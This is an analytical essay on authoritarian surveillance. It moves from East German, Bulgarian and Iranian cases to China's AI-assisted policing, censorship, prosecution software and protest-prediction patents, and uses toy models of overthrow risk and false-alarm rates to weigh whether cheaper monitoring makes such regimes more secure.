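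The sabotage result is more reliable, and it supports the view that surveillance works. Hager and Krakowski think that protest leaders discouraged shirking because it would have discredited their cause, but their sabotage data cover 1975 to 1979, before Solidarity existed. They answer that places with more protest in the 1980s also had more in the 1970s. Even so, fear of the police seems a simpler explanation for why people worked harder on Saturdays.

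### Complaints as a source of information

Rulers can learn about discontent from citizens' complaints as well as from the police. Communist governments encouraged citizens to complain about leaking roofs, rude officials and empty shops, and counted the letters. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov argues that such complaints are valuable because people volunteer them and they arrive while a problem is still small enough to fix. His book *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) distinguishes between assessing discontent after it appears openly and anticipating it through more sophisticated channels.

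Dimitrov defines the dictator's dilemma more broadly than Wintrobe does. *Martin Dimitrov on ‘Dictatorship and Information’* (Marquis, 2023) explains that, in his version, leaders lack the information about elite and popular discontent that they need to decide how much to repress and how much to concede. Complaints are especially useful for deciding what to concede. An informer can identify the man organising a rent strike, but the government can learn from 500 letters about damp flats what to repair so that tenants have no reason to strike.

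People complain only if they expect an answer and do not expect punishment. A government can therefore lose this source of information if its police frighten people or if it ignores their complaints. In Bulgaria the number of complaints declined in the years before 1989, as people lost faith that the state would help them. A government could easily mistake such a decline for contentment. With fewer people speaking to it willingly, it would then have to depend more on informers.

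The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023) interviewed Dimitrov about how gathering information keeps authoritarian governments in power longer. He thinks some of them largely solved the dilemma, and he does not conclude that ignorance brought down the communist regimes. Bulgaria's leader, Todor Zhivkov, was very well informed about popular discontent and about a plot against him in his own Politburo. His colleagues still removed him on 10 November 1989, the day after the Berlin Wall opened, when too few people were still willing to defend him.

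### Monitoring a crowd and firing on it

Iran's experience in January 2026 shows that a state's ability to monitor its population is distinct from its willingness to use force. At the end of December 2025, shopkeepers in Tehran began to protest about the collapse of the currency, and demonstrations spread across the country. The government had spent years expanding its use of cameras and its monitoring of phones and social media, but these did not prevent the protests. On 8 January it shut down the internet. Over that night and the next, security forces fired on crowds in many cities. By the government's own count they killed more than 3,000 people, and human rights groups reported considerably more deaths.

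Surveillance can help a government find protesters afterwards, as it did in China after November 2022. But Iran's internet shutdown must have cut the police off from much of the online activity they normally watched. At the most dangerous moment, the Iranian government gave up information to stop people from coordinating, and relied on soldiers and militiamen who would shoot.

East Germany had far more informers per person than Iran is likely to have. Despite this closer surveillance and a smaller, more peaceful opposition, the East German government was the less secure of the two. The difference was whether the security forces would fire on crowds, which depends on their loyalty, their fear of a change of government and, in East Germany's case, on Moscow.

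### Fewer revolts, but more surprising ones

These findings are compatible if surveillance reduces some dangers and not others. It works best against small groups that have to meet, recruit and plan, because each of these steps gives the police something to discover. It works much less well against a crowd of people who had no plans to protest until they saw others doing so. Against a split in the elite, it can give the leader a warning, but he still needs someone to arrest the plotters. (Xu suggests that surveillance may also reduce the risk of a military takeover, because rulers who prevent protests depend less on the army, though he leaves this for others to test.)

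The illustrative model can be extended to include sudden mass revolts and elite splits. Suppose that organised groups would bring down a ruler with probability 0.04 if he watched nobody, that surveillance $s$ reduces this to $0.04/(1+s)$, as before, and that sudden revolts and splits add a further risk of 0.02. Adding the two risks is a good approximation because both are small. The fourth column of the table assumes that surveillance has no effect on the second risk. The last column assumes that each unit of surveillance adds 0.005 to it, because people hide their opinions and the ruler is slower to see trouble coming.

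| Surveillance $s$ | Risk from organised groups | Risk from sudden revolt or split | Total risk | Total risk if surveillance also misleads the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.045 |
| 7 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.06 |

If surveillance doesn't mislead the ruler, more of it always makes him safer, but it changes how he is likely to fall. Sudden revolts and splits account for a third of the risk with no surveillance and four-fifths at $s=7$. Historians who study the collapse of heavily policed regimes will therefore find that most fell by surprise, and may conclude that surveillance made them vulnerable, even though it had more than halved their chance of falling.

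If surveillance does mislead the ruler, a moderate amount makes him safer but a very large amount does not. At $s=7$ he has crushed nearly all organised opposition, yet he is exactly as likely to fall as if he had no secret police. The Stasi's reporting in 1989 and the decline in Bulgarian complaints suggest that surveillance does mislead rulers, but nobody has measured the effect well enough to say at what point another informer makes the ruler less safe. A large apparatus and quiet streets are consistent with both columns, so an outsider who sees only these signs cannot tell whether the regime is unusually safe or no safer than one that watches nobody.

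## What artificial intelligence changes in China

Twentieth-century secret police struggled to find enough loyal staff, collected more than they could read, and relied on officials who had good reason to hide bad news. The Stasi had 91,000 employees, yet the reports that reached its headquarters had lost most of their original content. Artificial intelligence (AI) might remove some of these limits. Software can read every report in full, and it can do work that once required staff whose loyalty rulers secured with good flats and pensions. Chinese officials use the term *intelligentization* for building AI into police, security and military work, but their announcements often don't make clear which systems are in use and which are only planned.

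### Systems in daily use

The best-documented systems are police data platforms, which predate the current wave of AI. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) describes a police handbook that Tsinghua University published in 2018. The handbook includes screenshots of a system for the police of Hunan province. An officer could follow a person's hotel stays, train journeys and flights, see whom the person telephoned, and look up their bank records. The officer needed a login and the right permissions, but no court order. One screen showed the number of ex-convicts, drug users and members of ethnic minorities in the officer's district. NetAskari's journalists found that such systems often worked well. When they went to Xinjiang to report, police located them surprisingly fast, and plain-clothes officers sometimes met them at the station.

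The police also had the old problem of unread files. According to NetAskari, Chinese security agencies had always collected far more data than they could process, and many regional officers lacked the training to enter it properly. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help by summarising and comparing badly written records that older software could not use.

Local governments began adding these models in early 2025. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) collected many of the announcements in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). Hangzhou put a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek into its "City Brain", a system that combines data from across the city. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said their DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and the features of their vehicles. Ryan and colleagues warn that some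 of these capabilities may be marketing, since officials and suppliers both have a motive to exaggerate. In December 2025 they judged that city systems were at an early stage in using generative AI, but the models have improved a great deal in the year since.

AI already does much of the work of censorship. Chinese internet companies use it to scan posts and delete banned material within seconds. But Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers and found that employers still wanted people with "political acumen" who could recognise satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the party finds sensitive. More than 3,000 recruitment companies were supplying such workers in 2025. So far AI has made each censor far more productive, but companies still need censors, although Ryan and colleagues expect that need to shrink.

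Prosecutors also use AI. Shanghai's case-handling software, known as the 206 System, checks evidence and advises on whether to arrest a suspect. Two academics with inside access found that it used more than 50 variables, including the suspect's job, assets and credit history. A newer Shanghai system compares prosecutors' decisions with the model's recommendations. If the model recommends prosecution and the prosecutor disagrees, he must explain why and send a form to a superior for approval. This lets superiors monitor prosecutors, and would make it harder for a prosecutor to quietly spare a petitioner.

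### Plans to predict a crowd

There is much less evidence that AI can predict unrest. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) reports that Meng Jianzhu, then about to retire as China's security chief, briefed the country's top leaders in 2017 on using AI to predict threats to social order. The protests of November 2022 still took the leadership by surprise.

In February 2026, the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, examined recent patents. In one, the Fujian Police Academy proposes a system that uses sound sensors, cameras and official reports to warn police when an unusual number of people gather. If the system misses an incident, it uses the recordings to improve. A law university in Chongqing designed a system for places where petitioners meet officials. It detects raised voices and scans faces for strong emotion. It also rates petitioners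 as high risk if, for example, they have posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, have had no steady job for over a year, or have stayed indoors for a week.

A patent shows what its inventors want to build, and Chinese universities have rewarded staff for filing patents whether or not anybody uses them. The China Media Project calls full deployment an open question. A purchasing document is somewhat better evidence. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, ordered a platform that had to monitor gatherings in real time and trigger alarms, which officials could pass up to the district's City Brain. The document did not specify what kind of gathering would merit an alarm. Detecting a crowd that has already formed is much easier than predicting one, because cameras can be used to count the people in a square but not how many others would join them.

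| System | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Police platforms that link travel, hotel and phone records | Police handbook, journalists' experience | In use for years |
| Automated censorship with human reviewers | Company products, job advertisements | In use |
| Case-handling software for prosecutors | Academics with inside access | In use |
| Language models in police platforms | Announcements by local police | Installed in places, performance unknown |
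| Crowd alarms in Zhangjiang | Purchasing document | Ordered, performance unknown |
| Prediction of protests and scoring of petitioners | Patents | Proposed |

Official publicity blurs these differences. The Beijing Review article *AI-empowered safety* lists "predictive crime prevention" and disaster response together as parts of a new era that has already begun. More cities are likely to buy such systems. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) notes that Hong Kong announced plans for its own AI "City Brain" in September.

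### Why control could become cheaper and last longer

China has far fewer secret police officers for its population than East Germany had, but by Pei's account millions of informants share the work. Much of that work is clerical, such as noticing that a man who has just bought a train ticket to Beijing complained about his land last year. An officer might need an afternoon to check one passenger this way, while a computer can check every ticket as it is sold.

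In the illustrative model, when the cost of surveillance falls to a quarter of its previous level, a ruler buys three times as much and halves his risk of overthrow, although he is no more afraid than before. If AI lowers the cost this much, China's surveillance could grow for years without showing how secure its leaders feel.

AI also reduces a ruler's dependence on people who might take bribes, leak documents or side with a crowd. Chinese police forces that bought facial recognition later hired fewer officers. A regime that needs fewer people for surveillance has fewer to keep loyal. It could also survive an economic slump that would once have forced it to cut staff, as East Germany had to.

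Cheap monitoring may matter even more to rulers who want to change society. A Chinese law that took effect in the summer of 2026 makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents from instilling ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce such a broad law. If so, the law fits the version of the model in which a ruler values surveillance for its own sake. Once surveillance costs less than it is worth to him, he watches as many people as he can, however large or small the threat.

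Ryan and colleagues found that most commercial models handle languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly for close monitoring, because there are too few customers to justify the expense. For political reasons, the government is therefore paying for models that the market would not have produced, and it intends to use them to monitor and control communication in those languages.

None of these systems replaces soldiers who are willing to fire on a crowd. In Leipzig in October 1989, the authorities could see 70,000 people, and even with better software they would have faced the same decision about whether to shoot.

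### A better view of the same bureaucracy

Rinaldi and Mei (2026) argue in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that carries it out. AI platforms give the central authorities better information, which Rinaldi and Mei call "a workaround, not a restructuring". They warn that this attempt to remove old vulnerabilities may create new ones.

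Suppose a monitoring platform alerts Beijing that 50 unpaid building workers are travelling to a provincial capital to protest. The police who could stop them are paid by the county. Its party secretary decides whether to find the missing wages, detain the organisers or hope that another county will deal with the workers. His superiors now learn of the protest sooner, but his budget and career incentives haven't changed.

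Giving leaders in Beijing a better view of protests might even slow the police response. In November 2022 the police in Shanghai waited for instructions from Beijing while protests spread elsewhere. Officers who know that leaders in Beijing are watching live have more reason to wait for orders, because those leaders will see any mistake immediately.

Pooling data also creates a target for thieves. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered what appeared to be police records on about a billion Chinese people, after someone left a Shanghai database exposed online. The Stasi's paper files were too bulky to steal in this way. Shared software can also spread mistakes. A fault in a model that hundreds of police forces use will affect all of them, whereas a clerk's error in a county's own list affects only that county.

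If Xi fears a coup, as some of the rulers in Greitens's research did, he may have reasons to leave the bureaucracy divided. AI lets a leader collect information from many agencies without merging them, so he may prefer using it to reforming the bureaucracy. But whoever runs the platform that collects the information can see a great deal, possibly including the movements of other leaders.

Rinaldi and Mei's argument would hold even if AI made no mistakes, because even a perfect warning is of little use if the official who receives it would rather not act. Models are improving quickly, so any case against AI surveillance that relies on their present errors may soon be out of date.

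### A million people and ten threats

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue, by contrast, that no improvement to predictive systems will remove the errors that matter. Every such system needs a threshold for calling someone risky. Lowering it catches more real opponents but also more harmless people, who may become angry, while raising it to spare them means missing more opponents. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and think it is worst when real threats are rare.

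Their example is a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is 99 per cent accurate. Let $N$ be the number of people scanned, $T$ the number of real threats, $d$ the share of threats that the system catches and $f$ the share of harmless people it flags by mistake. The proportion of flags that are right is

$$\frac{dT}{dT+f(N-T)}.$$

In the first row of the table, where $d=0.99$ and $f=0.01$, the system correctly flags about 10 people and wrongly flags about 10,000, so only 0.1 per cent of its flags are right. The second row assumes a stricter threshold that catches 70 per cent of threats and wrongly flags one harmless person in a thousand.

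| Search | Threats caught | Threats missed | Harmless people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 10 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Whole population, stricter threshold | 7 | 3 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| Watch list of 10,000 that includes all ten | 10 | 0 | 100 | 9% |
| Watch list of 10,000 that includes five of the ten | 5 | 5 | 100 | 5% |

If an officer needs an hour to check each flag, the first search takes about 10,000 hours. Repeating it daily would take some 1,250 officers working eight-hour days. China has about two million police, or roughly 1,400 per million people, so false alarms would occupy almost the whole force. Many of the same people would be flagged every day, which would save time, but the workload would still be very heavy.

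The obvious objection, illustrated in the third row, is that police rarely search a whole population without any other information. If they start with a list of 10,000 people that includes all ten threats, they make about 110 checks to find the ten, which 14 officers can do in a day. About 9 per cent of those checks succeed, which is quite good by the standards of most detective work. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept much of this, including that AI can confirm the identity of someone the state already suspects and sort leads for human officers.

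A watch list helps only if the right people are on it. In the last row, half the threats are people the police have never noticed, and the system cannot find them however accurate it is. Many of the November 2022 protesters were probably in this group.

Better AI could still help. The 99 per cent figure is an assumption. If the system wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 10,000 and still caught nearly all the threats, a search of the whole population would do as well as the complete watch list. A second check by a different system could have the same effect, as long as the two systems don't make the same mistakes. Language models can also do some of the checking that would otherwise take an officer an hour. The problem of defining a threat remains. Police can train a system to recognise a wanted man's face because they know whose face it is, but nobody can label the people who will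 join a protest that hasn't begun.

The argument also depends on false alarms harming the regime. At the rate in the first row, a search of all 1.4 billion Chinese people would wrongly flag about 14 million. That is only a little more than the highest estimate of the number of people already on two Chinese blacklists. In Xinjiang, officials interned most of the people whom the police platform flagged in one week of 2017. Ryan and colleagues report that early versions of that platform wrongly classified some people as high risk and that police had orders to follow it anyway. A government willing to detain harmless people on this scale faces a much easier choice than the calibration dilemma suggests.

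Anastasopoulos and Lian answer that the innocent victims' grievances build up and eventually cause a backlash, and they cite the health codes and the protests of 2022. But the protesters were mainly angry about lockdowns, and a health code that never made a mistake would still have kept people at home. People in Xinjiang were treated far worse, and there was no comparable revolt. Backlash seems more likely when errors affect the majority, who can protest together, than when they fall on a minority.

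### Citizens who adapt and officials who cheat

People change their behaviour once they know what the police look for. They invent new slang, move to private chats or leave their phones at home. Demonstrators in 2022 held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to ban. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a model always learns from behaviour that has already changed.

But evading surveillance makes protest harder to organise. Someone who leaves his phone at home can't use it to call 500 people to a square, so surveillance can prevent protest without identifying anyone. Evasion can also attract attention. The petitioner system from Chongqing treats a week indoors as a sign of danger, and the Xinjiang platform flagged people for avoiding their neighbours. And evasion can fail. Ryan and colleagues report that in 2022 police traced and visited even protesters who had covered their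 faces and had no contact with officers at the time.

Officials may be harder to deal with than citizens, because they supply much of the data. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect officials to suppress alerts when Beijing demands stability and exaggerate them when it demands vigilance, while companies overstate how well their products work. A system trained on these records would learn what local officials chose to record. If police in one county have always detained petitioners and ignored angry taxi drivers, the system will probably rate petitioners as dangerous and taxi drivers as safe.

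AI can catch some of this cheating. One Huawei patent describes a way to pinpoint where neighbourhood grid workers took the photographs they upload, which would make it harder to fake a patrol. China's anti-corruption agencies also use AI to audit officials. But Cowhig (2026), who translated an article on that work, points out that the results depend on who controls the data and who decides what counts as abnormal. A provincial leader who can adjust those settings can protect his friends and expose his rivals.

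Political rules may distort the models' output. A national standard described by Ryan and colleagues requires companies that provide generative AI to reject any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal or undesirable". A model trained on filtered text might be as poor at describing why people are angry as Stasi analysts were at writing about emigration. The security services could presumably use unfiltered models, but a county police force that installs a standard commercial product may not have that choice.

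Even an unfiltered model could analyze only what people are willing to say. If they hide their opinions because they know that software reads their messages, preference falsification gets worse as monitoring improves, and AI could give Beijing a very detailed picture of opinions that people only pretend to hold.

### The Ministry of State Security's warning

On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an article on the dangers of AI. Cowhig (2026) translated it into English in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. Chen begins with the benefits of AI, which he calls a strategic technology. He describes innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement", then urges China to speed up work on a system for preventing and controlling AI risks.

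In Cowhig's summary, Chen fears that networks of AI accounts, which can produce varied, persuasive and apparently human discussion very cheaply, could threaten the country's ideological and political security and the party's hold on power. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (2026) adds that a fake video of Xi saying something he never said could spread instantly and cause unrest. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) makes clear that Chen was warning about hostile use of the technology, although some headlines suggested he thought AI would bring down the party by itself.

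This fear is reasonable. In Granovetter's model of crowds, a convincing fake video of a large demonstration could have the same effect as a real one while people believed it. Watching known dissidents would not prevent this, because its makers might be abroad and the people who reacted to it might never have protested before.

Other evidence suggests that Chinese leaders have become more worried. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reports that the hacking ability of the most advanced models is changing how Beijing views the dangers. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a commentary in the French journal Le Grand Continent, contrasts American executives, who had just called for slower development, with China's ruling party, which worries mostly about losing control of politics.

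But Chen's article is weaker evidence of fear than Xi's secret speeches on Xinjiang. Chen wrote it for publication, long after the surveillance build-up began, and it repeats phrases that Xi had used at an AI conference in July. A minister might write such an article because he is afraid, or because he wants to show that he agrees with his leader.

Chen might also want more power for his ministry. When the ministry blames a danger on hostile forces, it presents that danger as a problem for spy-catchers to solve. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) led with the proposal for a new control system, in which the ministry could expect a large role. The ministry has already been gaining central control over its local bureaus. Jamestown Foundation's *The Power Vertical* describes centralising reforms in 2000 and 2016–17, and explains that authority over personnel also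 brings control over budgets and staffing. Chen's article appeared in a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet and much of AI, so he was making his case within another agency's area of responsibility, though perhaps with its agreement.

The intelligence chief probably believed in the danger and also saw that it would justify a larger budget. His ministry's requests for money and staff would help to show which motive mattered more, particularly if the requests were for tools to detect fake videos and foreign accounts rather than for general powers. The government's fear of AI seems to have limits. More than 500 million Chinese people had used AI applications by the middle of 2026, and the state is still pushing the technology into schools, hospitals and factories. Leaders who thought AI was likely to bring them down would presumably have been more cautious.
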